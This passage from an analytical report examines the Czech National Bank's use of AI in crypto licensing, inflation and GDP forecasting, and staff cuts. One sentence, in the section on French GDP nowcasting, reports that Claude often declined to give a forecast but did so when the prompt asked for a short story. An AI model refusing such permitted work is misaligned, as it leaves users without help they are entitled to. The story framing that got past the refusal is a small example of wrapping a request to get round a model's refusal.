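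This problem remains even when experts make the final decision, because they can only weigh the defects that somebody has noticed. The CNB has not said whether its staff still read every document in full.

### How many firms obtained a licence

Very few applicants succeeded. The bank issued its first six licences on 11 February 2026. By 20 June it had issued eight, including licences for the Czech exchanges Anycoin and Coinmate, according to e15's *MiCA vstupuje do praxe. ČNB schválila osm kryptofirem, žádostí má stovky*. The total was 11 when the transitional period ended on 1 July, and was the same in late October.

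The bank's counts of applications differ slightly. It reported 248 received by February 2026, but its AI web page now gives 258 for 2025 alone. According to its *MiCA* (2026), it had assessed 251 by 1 July, 204 of them submitted under the transitional arrangement. That total includes notifications from banks and other firms that already had a financial licence and only had to tell the bank about their new services. The bank might have treated notifications and repeat applications differently in each count, but it has not said so.

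Eleven licences out of 251 is about 4%. The success rate among firms that needed a licence was somewhat higher, because the 251 include notifications from firms that did not need one. The bank has not published how many of the others it refused, how many withdrew, or how many cases it closed because the applicant never supplied missing documents.

It described many of the applications as "wholly insufficient" in content, and many came from firms with no verifiable track record, with virtual addresses or with plans to do business abroad. Only a very small proportion had a realistic and transparent business model, ownership structure and financing. A person can see within minutes that a nearly empty application is incomplete, so the AI tools would have been most useful for long, plausible files with a few hidden defects. There seem to have been fewer of those, so the tools may deserve less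 credit.

In February the bank said it had one of the highest numbers of applications in the EU, and by July it said it had the highest. According to the e15 article, no other EU regulator handled more. Outsiders cannot easily check this ranking, because the EU's public register lists licensed firms, not applicants. But the Czech caseload was clearly unusual. According to Skadden, all the EU's supervisors together had issued just over 40 licences when the rush came in July 2025, most of them in the Netherlands and Germany.

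### How much time did AI save?

The Czech National Bank says AI "significantly accelerates the routine and technical parts of the process". On its AI web page, it adds that the tools were an important help in meeting deadlines. In his Lupa.cz article on the new division, Sedlák also wrote that AI had helped the bank deal with the rush, and linked to an earlier Lupa.cz report on this. He gave no figures on time or errors either.

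"Significantly" could describe very different savings. If AI saved two hours on each of 250 applications, it would save 500 hours in total, or about three months of one person's work, which would be a modest help. If it saved two days on each, it would save more than two years of one person's work, which would probably justify a good part of the cost of the bank's AI equipment.

The bank got through the applications by 1 July, but that proves little about AI because the bank also brought in extra staff and many applications were poor. Waiting for applicants probably took up much of the time. If a firm had submitted a complete application on 31 July 2025, the bank would have had to decide by late September, or by late October if it stopped the clock. The bank granted the first licences in February. It says it kept to the deadlines, which can start again when an applicant sends more information.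 If so, either the first six firms applied later than July or their files were incomplete at first. AI can help the bank send a list of missing documents sooner, but the bank still has to wait for the applicant to write them.

Other countries do not offer a good comparison. In *FSC expects applications for licensing of Crypto Companies by 16 February*, Bulgaria's Financial Supervision Commission estimated that a review would take four to five months, which is shorter than the Czech wait from July to February. But this was a forecast that assumed nothing would interrupt the legal deadlines.

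A fair test would compare reviews of the same applications with and without AI. The bank could, for example, give each of 40 applications to two officials of similar experience, only one of whom uses the tool. A senior colleague would then list all the defects in each application. The bank would record the hours each official spent, including time spent checking the tool's flags, and count the missed defects and false alarms. It would also have to include the hours programmers spent building the tool.

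For an easier test, the bank could run the tool on archived applications as the firms first submitted them, and compare the results with the letters in which staff asked for corrections. This would measure how many defects the tool finds, but not how much time it saves. The test would need applications that staff reviewed without AI, because otherwise the bank would partly be comparing the tool with itself. The applications from early 2025 might qualify, but there are only a few.

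The rush of applications has ended. According to Chvátal, the bank received only five new ones between the start of July and late October 2026, two of them from firms that had applied before. Staff can easily read that many without AI, so any further savings will have to come from using the tools on other kinds of supervisory files.

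## Can AI forecast inflation and GDP as well as the bank's economists?

So far, AI has forecast economic growth in the current quarter roughly as well as the bank's economists. In a comparison the CNB has run since 2023, a machine-learning model missed actual growth by 0.22 percentage points on average, and the economists missed it by 0.21. The evidence on inflation is weaker. In a test on past data, a chatbot did slightly better than the bank's main model, but its training text may have included the outcome. A machine-learning model from 2026 did better than simple statistical methods, but the paper on it does not compare it with the economists' forecasts.

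Bank economists outside the AI Division did this work, with Governor Michl as a co-author, and published all three studies in some form before the division opened. The division coordinates AI projects and does not make forecasts.

The 2025 study used chatbots, which were asked for a forecast in ordinary words. The two 2026 studies used machine-learning models fitted to economic statistics. Those models cannot read or write sentences, so the results for one kind of AI are little guide to how well the other would forecast.

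### Asking chatbots about inflation

The economists published their chatbot test on 4 February 2025. They used two language models, OpenAI's o1 and xAI's Grok 2. The method came from Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, who had used it to forecast American inflation.

For each quarter from Q1 2019 to Q3 2024, the model received a prompt to assume it was that quarter, "with no access to any later information", and to give its best independent forecast of Czech inflation for the next year. The prompt contained no statistics.

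The economists scored the 19 forecasts for inflation between the first quarter of 2020 and the third quarter of 2024. They compared them with the forecasts of financial market analysts and of the CNB's core model, known as g3+. Their measure was the root mean square error, or RMSE:

RMSE = √(average of (forecast − actual inflation)²)

Squaring makes large misses count far more than small ones. One miss of 8 percentage points adds as much to the total as 64 misses of 1 point. The table gives the errors in percentage points.

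| Period | OpenAI o1 | Grok 2 | Market analysts | CNB core model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable inflation (to early 2021) | 1.09 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| High inflation (to early 2023) | 7.94 | 9.05 | 9.99 | 8.41 |
| Return to 2% (to autumn 2024) | 1.81 | 3.45 | 2.31 | 0.50 |
| Whole period | 5.28 | 6.19 | 6.63 | 5.48 |

Over the whole period o1 had the smallest error, but the ranking depends almost entirely on eight quarters of high inflation, which account for about 95% of o1's total squared error and 99% of the core model's. *Governor's Lecture at MIT* (Michl, 2026) puts the peak of Czech inflation at 18%, in September 2022. No forecast in the comparison came close to that a year ahead, and o1 ranked first because it missed the surge by slightly less than the others. In the other 11 quarters combined, o1's error works out at about 1.5 percentage points, against 0.65 for the core model.

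The Czech National Bank concluded that the language models were particularly good at catching changes of trend, such as a sharp rise in inflation. For most of 2021, o1 forecast a persistent increase, while the analysts expected inflation to return quickly to the target. But the language models did poorly when inflation later fell back towards 2%. The core model's error was then less than a third of o1's, and Grok 2 forecast that inflation would stay high for longer than it did.

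The economists suggested that o1 did better than Grok 2 because it works through the available information repeatedly before answering, while Grok 2 answers at once. They could not check this because they could not see how either model arrives at a number or which assumptions about interest rates and the exchange rate it uses. The answers are also partly random, which makes them hard to reproduce. The economists recommended the models as a support tool for analysts but said the models could not yet replace traditional methods. Central Banking's *CNB study highlights AI’s limits as inflation forecasting tool* emphasized the second point.

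### Did the chatbots already know the answer?

A forecasting test on past data can suffer from look-ahead bias, where the forecaster has information from after the date of the forecast. Language models are especially prone to it. Both o1 and Grok 2 came out in 2024, and their training text probably included many articles about the Czech inflation of 2022. Prompting such a model to imagine that it is September 2021 doesn't change its parameters, which reflect what people wrote later.

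The only safeguard against hindsight in the CNB's test was the instruction to ignore later information. A model may avoid mentioning later events and still lean towards a higher number, because so much of its training text links Czechia with high inflation. The analysts had no such help because they made their forecasts at the time.

Neither model simply reproduced the official figures, since a model that did so would not have missed by 8 points. But o1's lead over the core model in the period of high inflation was only about half a point, and slight memorization of the surge could easily account for that. The most interesting finding, o1's early warning in 2021, is therefore the one that look-ahead bias could most easily have produced.

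A sound test would use only quarters after the model's training data ended, and in early 2025 there were too few of these to draw any conclusions. The bank could instead record a chatbot's forecast every quarter from now on and wait a year for each result, but AI companies replace their models so quickly that most would be out of date before the bank had ten results. The table above records what early 2025 models did. Much stronger models have long since replaced both o1 and Grok 2, so the bank can't use the table to judge how a chatbot from late 2026 would perform.

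### Sorting supermarket prices

The same article described a more modest use of language technology that may prove more useful. The CNB automatically collects millions of food prices from online shops, which can help it estimate inflation before the official figure appears. To use a price, the bank has to know which category of the consumer basket the product belongs to. Shops' own sections are an unreliable guide. A shop may list baby food under "For children", for example, and not under food.

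The economists took thousands of products from the Czech online store of the supermarket chain Tesco. They converted each product name into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, and used it to match the product with the nearest category. These matches agreed with a classification based on Tesco's sections for 99.7% of products in the broadest categories, such as food and non-alcoholic drinks, and for 80.1% in the narrowest, such as butter and margarine.

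The method is supposed to improve on Tesco's sections, so agreement with them does not show that it is accurate. Where the two disagree, somebody has to check the product to see which is right. The economists also did not measure whether better sorting made their inflation estimates more accurate.

### How a quantile regression forest works

In April 2026, the CNB published a quite different forecasting model. *AI-Based Forecasting of Czech Inflation* (Blaha, Botka and colleagues, 2026) uses a quantile regression forest, a machine-learning method that gives a range of possible outcomes along with a single forecast. Michl presented the paper in his lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

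The building block is a regression tree, which sorts past months into groups using a series of yes-or-no questions. The first might be whether producer prices in Germany rose by more than 0.5%, and the next whether the koruna weakened. The training procedure tries many questions and keeps those that best separate months followed by high inflation from months followed by low inflation. To make a forecast, the software uses the same questions to place the current month in a group, then averages the inflation that followed the past months in that group.

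A single tree is unreliable because slightly different historical data can lead to quite different questions. A random forest therefore averages the forecasts of hundreds of trees. The software builds each tree from a random sample of the past months and considers only a random selection of the indicators for each question. This makes the trees' errors differ, so they partly cancel out in the average.

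A quantile regression forest uses the same trees but keeps the individual past outcomes instead of only their average. A past month gets more weight the more often it lands in the same group as the current month. The software can then calculate quantiles from these weighted outcomes. The 90% quantile, for instance, is the figure that inflation should stay at or below nine times out of ten.

Suppose the current month resembles ten past months equally closely, and that they were followed by monthly inflation rates of 0.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2%. Half of these rates are 0.2% or lower, so the 50% quantile, or median, is 0.2%. Nine of the ten are 0.8% or lower, so the 90% quantile is 0.8%.

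Most users of such forests take the median or the mean as their forecast. Blaha and colleagues instead used a weighted average of several quantiles and let the weights change every month. Their best version uses five:

forecast = *w*₁₀*q*₁₀ + *w*₂₅*q*₂₅ + *w*₅₀*q*₅₀ + *w*₇₅*q*₇₅ + *w*₉₀*q*₉₀

Here *q*₉₀ is the 90% quantile, *w*₉₀ is its weight, and the five weights add up to 1. The software chooses the weights that would have given the smallest squared errors over a window of 12 past months, where an error counts half as much as one made six months later. If the forecasts have been too low, weight moves to the upper quantiles.

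The next table continues the example with two possible sets of weights, one for a calm period and one for a period when inflation has repeatedly exceeded the forecast.

| Quantile | Monthly inflation | Weight in a calm period | Weight after low forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0% | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 25% | 0.1% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 75% | 0.5% | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 90% | 0.8% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
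| **Forecast** | | **0.27%** | **0.38%** |

If prices kept rising at these rates for a year, annual inflation would be about 3.3% in the calm case and 4.7% in the other. The economists also limit each weight to keep the forecast from changing too abruptly. The weight on the 90% quantile, for instance, cannot exceed 0.15. With these limits, the forecast in this example cannot be higher than 0.38%.

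### How well the forest forecast inflation

The economists used 72 monthly indicators from May 2002 to September 2025, including wages, business confidence, producer prices, commodity prices and the exchange rate. Many of the indicators describe Germany and other trading partners, because a small open economy imports much of its inflation. The economists first trained the model on data up to December 2010 and forecast monthly inflation 3, 6, 9 and 12 months ahead. They then repeatedly added a month of data and retrained the model until they reached the end of the dataset. Each forecast came from a model trained only on earlier months, so look-ahead bias is a much smaller concern than with the chatbots.

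They compared the results with four linear methods. The simplest, a random walk, predicts that inflation will stay at its latest value. An autoregressive model predicts inflation from the previous three months, and a variant called ARIMA also uses past forecast errors. The most complex method combines about 500 small quantile regressions. The table shows each method's RMSE in percentage points.

| Months ahead | Random walk | Autoregressive | ARIMA | Combined regressions | Forest |
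|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.710 | 0.716 | 0.739 | 0.669 |
| 6 | 0.715 | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.748 | 0.661 |
| 9 | 1.005 | 0.753 | 0.787 | 0.765 | 0.712 |
| 12 | 0.874 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.659 | 0.662 |

Up to nine months ahead, the forest's error was 5% to 8% smaller than its best rival's. At 12 months, the combined regressions were slightly more accurate. Only the six-month gain was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, meaning that chance alone would be unlikely to produce a difference that large. These gains are modest and may be slightly overstated, because the economists tried three versions of the changing weights and kept the one that did best over the same years shown in the table.

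The changing weights reduced the error by 5% to 8% compared with the median of the same forest, depending on the horizon. But across the whole range of outcomes, the forest and the combined regressions scored almost the same.

The four methods that the forest was compared with do not include the g3+ model or the forecast that the bank's staff prepare for the board. Beating an autoregressive model is a reasonable first test, since such simple methods are surprisingly hard to beat at forecasting inflation. But it does not show that the forest would beat the bank's economists, who have more information than three months of past inflation.

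The forest also failed during the inflation surge of 2021 to 2023, when a good forecast would have been most useful. Inflation rose above the top of the range that the model had given six months earlier, which was meant to contain the outcome nine times out of ten. A forest cannot forecast a figure beyond the highest or lowest in its data, because it only reuses past outcomes. In the invented example, no choice of weights could produce a forecast above 1.2%. The Czech data from 2002 to 2020 contained almost only low and stable inflation.

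Blaha and colleagues argue that the model can cope with such episodes now that its training data include the surge. They support this by analyzing how well the retrained model fits the surge, but a flexible model usually fits the months it was trained on. Only another surge would test the claim, and it might have different causes.

Michl said in his MIT lecture that the new model "is not a black box". The economists used Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a forecast among the indicators behind it. The software replaces an indicator's current value with typical past values, notes how much the forecast changes, and averages this over many combinations of the other indicators. On this measure, inflation expectations contributed most to the upper end of the range at the height of the surge, while domestic activity and producer prices have mattered more recently. This gives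 more insight into a forecast than a chatbot offers, but the paper warns that the shares do not describe causes. When indicators move together, the method can attribute part of one's contribution to another.

The model's results also don't determine what the board should do. The paper finds that the risk of high inflation has been somewhat greater since mid-2024 than before the pandemic, and advises caution in cutting interest rates. It also finds that much of this risk comes from fuel prices, which Czech interest rates hardly influence, and concludes that this makes the risk a weaker reason for tight policy. In his lecture, subtitled "Forever Hawkish", Michl argued for keeping rates higher for longer.

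### Estimating growth before the statistics arrive

The closest thing to a direct comparison between AI and the bank's economists concerns gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces. Official figures for a quarter appear only after it has ended, so central banks estimate current growth from data that are published sooner, which is called nowcasting. The Czech National Bank's *How accurate are AI models at nowcasting GDP?* (July 2026) compared such estimates, and Michl presented updated results in his November lecture at Kyoto University, *AI forecasts GDP as well as economists*.

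The AI model in this comparison was a random forest of 1,000 trees. According to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026), the bank uses dozens of indicators that are available before the GDP figures, including weekly data on electricity consumption and truck traffic. The bank had already worked with such data in 2021, when its economists, including Michl, introduced the Rushin index, which combines electricity use, motorway tolls and Google searches for unemployment benefits into a weekly measure of the economy.

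The economists and the forest had the same data and made their estimates on the same day. The economists could use all the bank's models and their own judgement, while the forest ran without human intervention. The forest's average error was 0.22 percentage points, and the economists' was 0.21.

The bank has run the comparison live since 2023, so the forest made its estimates before anybody knew the outcome. Look-ahead bias therefore cannot explain the forest's success, which is a major advantage of this test over the chatbot study.

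However, the comparison covers at most 15 quarters, from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2026. If it covers all 15, the forest's errors add up to about 3.30 points and the economists' to 3.15, so the two would have been equal if the forest had come 0.15 points closer in a single quarter. The gap of 0.01 points in average error has no practical meaning, because the Czech Statistical Office reports quarterly growth to only one decimal place.

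A tiny gap does not prove that the two are equally good either. Suppose the difference between their errors typically varies by 0.15 points from quarter to quarter. With 15 quarters, the usual margin of uncertainty around the average difference would be about 0.08 points in each direction. The forest's true average error could then be anywhere from 0.07 points smaller than the economists' to 0.09 points larger. Either would be a substantial difference on an error of about 0.2 points. The bank will need many more years of results to narrow this range.

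The economists' estimates were also not fully independent of the forest's. The bank began adding machine learning to its nowcasting in 2023, and the economists combined all the bank's models, presumably including the forest. If they saw the forest's estimate before settling on their own, their 0.21 partly reflects it. The comparison would then measure how much the other models and human judgement add to the forest's estimate, which on these figures is very little.

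It would help to know how well a simple rule would have done, such as always forecasting the average growth of recent years. Even this rule can have a small error when growth is steady, and the comparison began after the pandemic, the largest recent shock to the economy. A random forest trained only on years of steady growth may do much worse than an economist who hears that factories are about to close.

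Other studies suggest that the random forest's good result was not due to chance. *Random Forest as a Model for Czech Forecasting* (Gawthorpe, 2021) found that a random forest forecast one step ahead more accurately than both the CNB and the Czech finance ministry. *Nowcasting GDP using machine learning methods* (Kant, Pick and de Winter, 2024) compared several methods on Dutch data from 1992 to 2018 and found that the random forest gave the most accurate nowcasts on average.

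Michl went further in Kyoto, predicting that AI alone would soon outperform the economists. He also said, "The judge remains human." For now, saving labour may matter more than accuracy. If one program can match the combined work of several models and a team, the economists can spend more time on events the program handles badly, such as sudden policy changes or strikes.

### What chatbots made of French growth

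The Czech work did not test chatbots on GDP growth, but *LLMs vs. econometric models for nowcasting GDP growth* (André, Bessec and Goulby, 2025) tested them on French GDP. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for the current quarter's growth three times per quarter from 2010 to 2023, without giving them any data. They compared the answers with those of statistical models that the Banque de France uses for the same task.

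In the 48 quarters outside 2020 and 2021, the central bank's models were more accurate, although the chatbots' RMSE was only about 0.20 percentage points. When the researchers included the pandemic, the best chatbots were more accurate, with an error of about 1 point compared with 2.9 for the bank's two main models. The pattern was similar in the Czech inflation test, where the core model did better in ordinary times and o1 did better during the surge.

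One innocent explanation is that chatbots can use news. By early April 2020, newspapers had reported that France was in lockdown, but a model built on business surveys had no comparable event in its data. The comparison was also rather unfair to the Banque de France, which switched from these models to a dashboard of faster data during the pandemic.

Look-ahead bias is the more troubling explanation, and André and colleagues checked for it more carefully than the CNB did. They read the comments that the chatbots wrote alongside their estimates for December 2019 and January 2020, and found mentions of strikes and protests but not of a pandemic. But at least some of those estimates were for the last quarter of 2019, when there was no reason to mention a virus. Better evidence against look-ahead bias is that the chatbots came closer to the first official estimate of growth than to the later,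 revised figure, whereas a model that was recalling the official statistics might well have come closer to the revised one.

The researchers also extended the test to 2024, past the training cutoff of most of the models, and their conclusions held. But this added only four quarters, all of them ordinary. The evidence for the chatbots' advantage in a crisis still comes from one pandemic, which their training text covered at great length.

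The French study also found that the chatbots were more accurate when asked in English, even though the question was about France. This could matter to a Czech bank, since the internet holds far less text in Czech than in French. Claude often declined to give a forecast, but all the models gave one when the prompt asked for a short story in which the governor of the Banque de France announces it. Asking for a story did not make the forecasts more accurate.

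The CNB's success with GDP is consistent with these results, because its forest model used fresh data on the economy, while the French chatbots relied on what they had learned in training. *BISTRO* (2026), an article from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, introduced a model that combines features of both. It has the same basic architecture as a language model but learns from economic time series. It is designed for general forecasting, so a central bank would not have to build a separate model for each task.

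### Does the official forecast use any of this?

The CNB's official forecast is still based on the g3+ model. *CNB's Forecasting and Policy Analyses System* (Czech National Bank, 2024) lists it as the tool for the medium term, and *Assessment of the fulfilment of the 2024 forecasts* (Moučka, Pokorný and Vivodíková, 2026) calls it the "basic unifying element" of the bank's forecasts. Staff adjust the model's results where they think it misses something.

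The g3+ model is a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, built from equations for how households, firms and the central bank behave. The staff can use it to estimate what would happen to inflation if the board raised interest rates by half a point. A forest cannot do this reliably, because it only captures which conditions have tended to occur together in the past. This is a good reason for a board that sets interest rates to keep a model like g3+, even if a forest forecasts slightly better.

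Michl is dissatisfied with it all the same. He said at MIT that the previous generation of DSGE models had failed. In 2022 the model implied that the bank should raise its main interest rate from 7% to 8%, 9%, 10% or higher. The board kept the rate at 7%, and inflation was back at 2% by February 2024. From 2021 to 2023 the model's one-year-ahead inflation forecasts were also less accurate than those from models at the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Swedish and Norwegian central banks.

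The model looks better in the CNB's own chatbot test. It forecast inflation's return to 2% with an error of 0.50 points, by far the smallest of the four, although it had called for higher rates than the board chose. Michl said that the fall in world commodity prices was crucial to the return, so the episode does not clearly show whether the model's advice was wrong.

Outside reviewers recommended that the bank stop relying on one main model, and since January 2025 it has been developing an alternative partly based on economic theory. The bank has presented the quantile regression forest as one more candidate. The paper gives its authors' views, not necessarily the bank's. The CNB has not said that the forest's inflation figures enter the official forecast, and the chatbot test was only a demonstration.

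The GDP forest is closer to real use. Economists combine it with other models to estimate current growth. A medium-term forecast has to start from an estimate of where the economy stands now, so machine learning probably already has a small influence on the forecast that the board sees before it sets interest rates.

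## Did AI lead to layoffs at the bank?

AI probably didn't lead to layoffs in the way the Lupa.cz headline suggests. The only staff cut of that size that the CNB has dated took place in 2023, before the bank bought its first ChatGPT licences in 2024. At the time, Governor Michl presented the cut as a response to the bank's losses. AI may since have taken over some of the work of the abolished posts. Michl's official biography says it has, but doesn't name the posts.

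### What Michl said

The second half of Sedlák's headline means roughly that introducing AI has already led to layoffs too. His only evidence is the July 2026 interview on the CNB's website, in which Michl spoke of using AI to tidy up the bank's processes. Sedlák then wrote that this had also affected staff numbers, and quoted Michl as saying that the bank had already let five percent of its people go. Michl said they were not bad at their jobs and he valued them highly, but "our work can be done more productively".

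The link between AI and the dismissals therefore comes from Sedlák's connecting sentence. Michl gave productivity as the reason, and a bank can become more productive without AI, for example by merging two departments or dropping an unused report.

Sedlák had some grounds for his interpretation. Michl had been talking about AI, and he went on to say that employees would get the most modern technology and must work hard to build the bank on AI, so a reader could easily conclude that AI had made the posts unnecessary. But in the quoted passage Michl did not give the most important fact here, which is when the people had left.

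### The cut in 2023

According to the bank's official biography of Michl, the CNB cut its staff positions by 5.1% in 2023, the largest cut in over a decade. The savings drive had started earlier, and the bank's annual report for 2022 had a chapter on the path to greater efficiency, with a section on reductions in operating costs. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of November that year.

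Michl explained the cut in March 2024, in the bank's announcement *CNB records a profit of CZK 55.1 billion in 2023*. He said that the board had inherited a cumulative loss of CZK 487 billion, the largest in the bank's history, and had started by streamlining the bank, with 5% fewer employees and three fewer executive directors. The announcement does not mention AI. Michl gave this explanation within months of the cut, so it deserves more weight than a remark he made in 2026, when he was promoting the bank's AI plans.

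AI could still have played some part. The bank began adding machine learning to its estimates of economic growth in 2023, but a model that produces a few figures each quarter cannot replace one post in twenty. Some employees may also have tried ChatGPT on their own. The board might have abolished posts because it expected AI to take over the work soon, but Michl did not mention this when he explained the decision.

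### How the bank lost CZK 487 billion

Staffing had almost nothing to do with the loss. The bank lost CZK 37.7 billion in 2021 and CZK 411.9 billion in 2022, according to Czech Daily's *Czech National Bank reports record loss of CZK 411.9 billion in 2022*. The main causes were a fall in the value of its bonds and shares and higher interest payments to Czech banks. The CNB pays interest on the spare money that commercial banks deposit with it, so its costs rise at once when it raises rates to fight inflation. Michl took office in July 2022, so some of the loss he called inherited may date from his first six months.

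Cutting staff could do very little to reduce a loss of this size. The Czech National Bank's *Annual Financial Statements* for 2024 also list the main items for 2023. Interest, securities, currency gains, fees and other operating income together brought in about CZK 59.6 billion that year, after interest costs. Since the profit was CZK 55.1 billion, everything else cost about CZK 4.5 billion, including salaries. Even if salaries had made up that whole sum, a 5% saving would have been only about CZK 225 million:

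5% × CZK 4.5 billion = CZK 0.225 billion

That is less than 0.05% of the accumulated loss. It is also less than 1% of the 2023 increase in the interest the CNB paid to financial institutions, which was CZK 28 billion.

Michl said that the bank had erased part of the loss "in this way", meaning by streamlining. Streamlining made only a trivial contribution, because the profit came from a return of CZK 207 billion on the bank's reserves. The reserves have remained the source of the bank's profit since then. The Czech National Bank's *2025*, a summary of that year's results, reports a total profit of CZK 133 billion over three years and attributes it to the gradual change in the make-up of the reserves.

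The loss did not force the board to cut staff either. The bank said in March 2024 that the loss had no bearing on its independence or credibility. A central bank can operate for years with accumulated losses that would ruin a commercial bank. The loss probably mattered more as a justification for cuts, since it is awkward to defend a growing payroll just after reporting a record loss. A year later, in the bank's summary titled *2024*, Michl gave a more general reason for savings, saying that public institutions should be managed efficiently.

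### Posts, vacancies and dismissals

The biography refers to staff positions, Michl referred to employees in 2024, and in 2026 he spoke of people the bank had let go. These numbers can be very different. A staff position is a post in the bank's approved plan. The bank can abolish a vacant post without anyone leaving, or a filled one when its holder retires, resigns or is dismissed.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 posts, 950 of them filled, and abolishes 51 posts, or 5.1% of the total. The table shows three ways it could do this.

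| Approach | Vacant posts abolished | Posts abolished after a retirement or resignation | People dismissed | Change in number of employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly vacancies | 50 | 1 | 0 | −0.1% |
| A mixture | 20 | 21 | 10 | −3.3% |
| Dismissals only | 0 | 0 | 51 | −5.4% |

All three would let the bank announce a 5.1% cut in positions, but only the last would match what Michl said in 2026.

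The bank's costs suggest that people really did leave. A vacant post costs almost nothing, so abolishing it saves almost nothing. In 2024, according to the Czech National Bank, staff pay rose by 4.4% but total personnel costs rose by only 0.5%, partly because of a 5% reduction in the number of employees. If the 4.4% refers to average pay per person, and other personnel costs rose at the same rate, the change in the average number of employees was roughly:

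1.005 / 1.044 − 1 = −3.7%

This is only an estimate, but vacancies alone could not explain it. The calculation cannot distinguish people the bank dismissed from people who retired or found other jobs. The only evidence that the bank dismissed all five percent is that Michl used the verb *propustili*, perhaps loosely.

Michl's reference to productivity may also be less informative than it sounds. The Czech Labour Code lets an employer dismiss people as redundant if it decides to reduce staff to make work more efficient. A change in technical equipment is another permitted reason. His explanation is close to the standard legal wording for the first reason, which employers used long before language models existed.

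### Was there a second cut?

Michl's five percent and the 5.1% in his biography probably refer to the same staff cut, but the bank's statements do not prove it. Michl had already rounded the 2023 cut to 5% in March 2024. His biography also lists only one staff cut, although it covers events as late as 2025, including awards he won that year. Two cuts of about 5% would have reduced the number of posts by nearly 10%, and Michl would presumably have mentioned that because he is proud of his savings.

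The summary of the 2024 results is more ambiguous, because the bank listed the 5% reduction among the reasons for that year's low costs without saying when it happened, so a reader could take it for a new cut. But people who leave during one year also reduce the average number of employees in the next. The average for 2024 would have been 2.6% lower than the average for 2023 if 5.1% of the staff had left at an even pace during 2023, and 5.1% lower if they had all left on the last day of that year. The estimate of 3.7% lies between the two, so the 2023 cut can explain the savings in 2024 without a second one.

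This does not rule out a further cut in 2025 or early 2026. Year-end headcounts would show whether there was one, since a second five percent cut would appear as another drop of about that size. Even then, AI would not be the only possible cause, because in 2024 the bank was also carrying out what it called an extensive transformation of its branch network, which could reduce regional staff regardless of AI use.

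### Which posts did AI take over?

The best evidence that AI affected jobs at the bank is a sentence in Michl's official biography: "Some phased-out positions have been taken over by AI". Given the dates, this most likely means that the bank abolished the posts first and AI tools took over part of the work from 2024 onwards. Until then, colleagues would have done the work, or nobody would have. On this reading, which is compatible with the March 2024 explanation, AI helped the bank manage with fewer people but did not cause the cut.

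The biography doesn't give the number of posts, the job titles or the names of the tools, and none of the bank's best-known uses of AI is an obvious match for its account. The bank temporarily moved extra people onto the crypto licence applications. Economists still estimate growth alongside the random forest. The HR Bot could plausibly take over some of a personnel office's work, but it arrived in September 2026, after the interview. The general chat tools might have taken over translation, drafting or summaries, but these tasks are usually only part of a person's job.

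It is therefore difficult to say that AI has "taken over" a post. Suppose an assistant wrote press summaries, filed contracts and organised meetings. A language model could write the summaries, but if the bank abolished the post, someone else would have to file the contracts and organise the meetings. One could test the biography's claim by asking whether the bank would have to hire more staff if it switched off its AI tools. If the existing staff could do the work without them, AI did not really replace anyone.

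The Czech National Bank says on its AI web page that it aims to simplify routine work and free its experts for strategic and complex tasks. It could keep all its staff and use the time saved for those tasks, but it could also manage with fewer people, so the stated aim does not show whether the board will cut jobs.

Employers also have a motive to credit AI with cuts they made for other reasons, because technical progress sounds better than saving money. Koutský makes this argument in *Propouštění kvůli AI je mnohdy clona* (roughly, "Layoffs because of AI are often a smokescreen"), published on Lupa.cz, which also ran the layoffs headline. He writes that the AI explanation often hides reckless spending, cost cutting and incompetent management. The CNB fits this description only in part, because it openly gave saving money as its first reason and mentioned AI later.

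Sedlák quotes no employee or trade union, so everything known about the layoffs comes from the bank's management. Former employees could say whether the bank dismissed them, what work they had done and who or what does it now. There may also be official records, because Czech law requires an employer with more than 300 staff to notify the labour office and consult the employees' representatives if it makes at least 30 people redundant within 30 days. The bank may never have reached that threshold if it spread the departures over a year or if most people left voluntarily.

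### What the bank's economists say about AI and jobs

In the same month as Michl's interview, the bank published research on which Czech jobs AI could change. Livorova and Sveda (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labour in Czechia*, estimated that current AI systems can perform, support or transform 23.2% of the tasks in Czech employees' occupations. They call this share "exposure" and stress that it is not a forecast of job losses. The Czech National Bank's staff profile *Josef Švéda* lists Sveda as AI Programme Lead, responsible for strategy, governance and introducing AI across departments.

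The estimate starts from a model of the American labour market that Sveda developed with two co-authors, Auer and Köpfer. It covers 711 occupations, according to the Czech National Bank's *CNB seminar "The Rise of Generative AI"* (2025). For each occupation, the model uses the importance of various cognitive skills and the level at which a worker needs them. AI can perform a skill only if the level is within its capabilities and the work involves a computer. In simplified form, the exposure of an occupation is:

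exposure = importance of the skills AI can perform / importance of all skills

A hypothetical licensing clerk needs four skills. Entering data has an importance of 2 and requires level 2. Reading reports has an importance of 3 and requires level 3. Judging whether a manager is competent has an importance of 4 and requires level 5. Interviewing applicants in person has an importance of 3 and involves no computer. If AI can work up to level 3.2, it can enter the data and read the reports, so the clerk's exposure is 5/12, or 42%. If AI reaches level 5, it can also judge the managers, and exposure rises to 9/12, or 75%.

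The result therefore depends heavily on how capable the economists assume AI is. Livorova and Sveda set this parameter at 3.2 because that value gives results close to other researchers' estimates from 2024 and 2025. Models have improved a lot since then, so the same method would probably give a higher figure with a capability level suited to late 2026.

To apply the American scores to Czechia, the economists matched Czech occupations to American ones. They used AI to describe the tasks in each Czech occupation and find the American occupation that resembled it most. They also used existing conversion tables between the European and American lists of occupations. They then assigned the scores to 1.8 million people in a Czech earnings survey for 2024, which covers all firms with at least 250 employees and a sample of smaller ones. The method assumes that a Czech job involves much the same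 work as its American counterpart, and it gives everyone in an occupation the same score.

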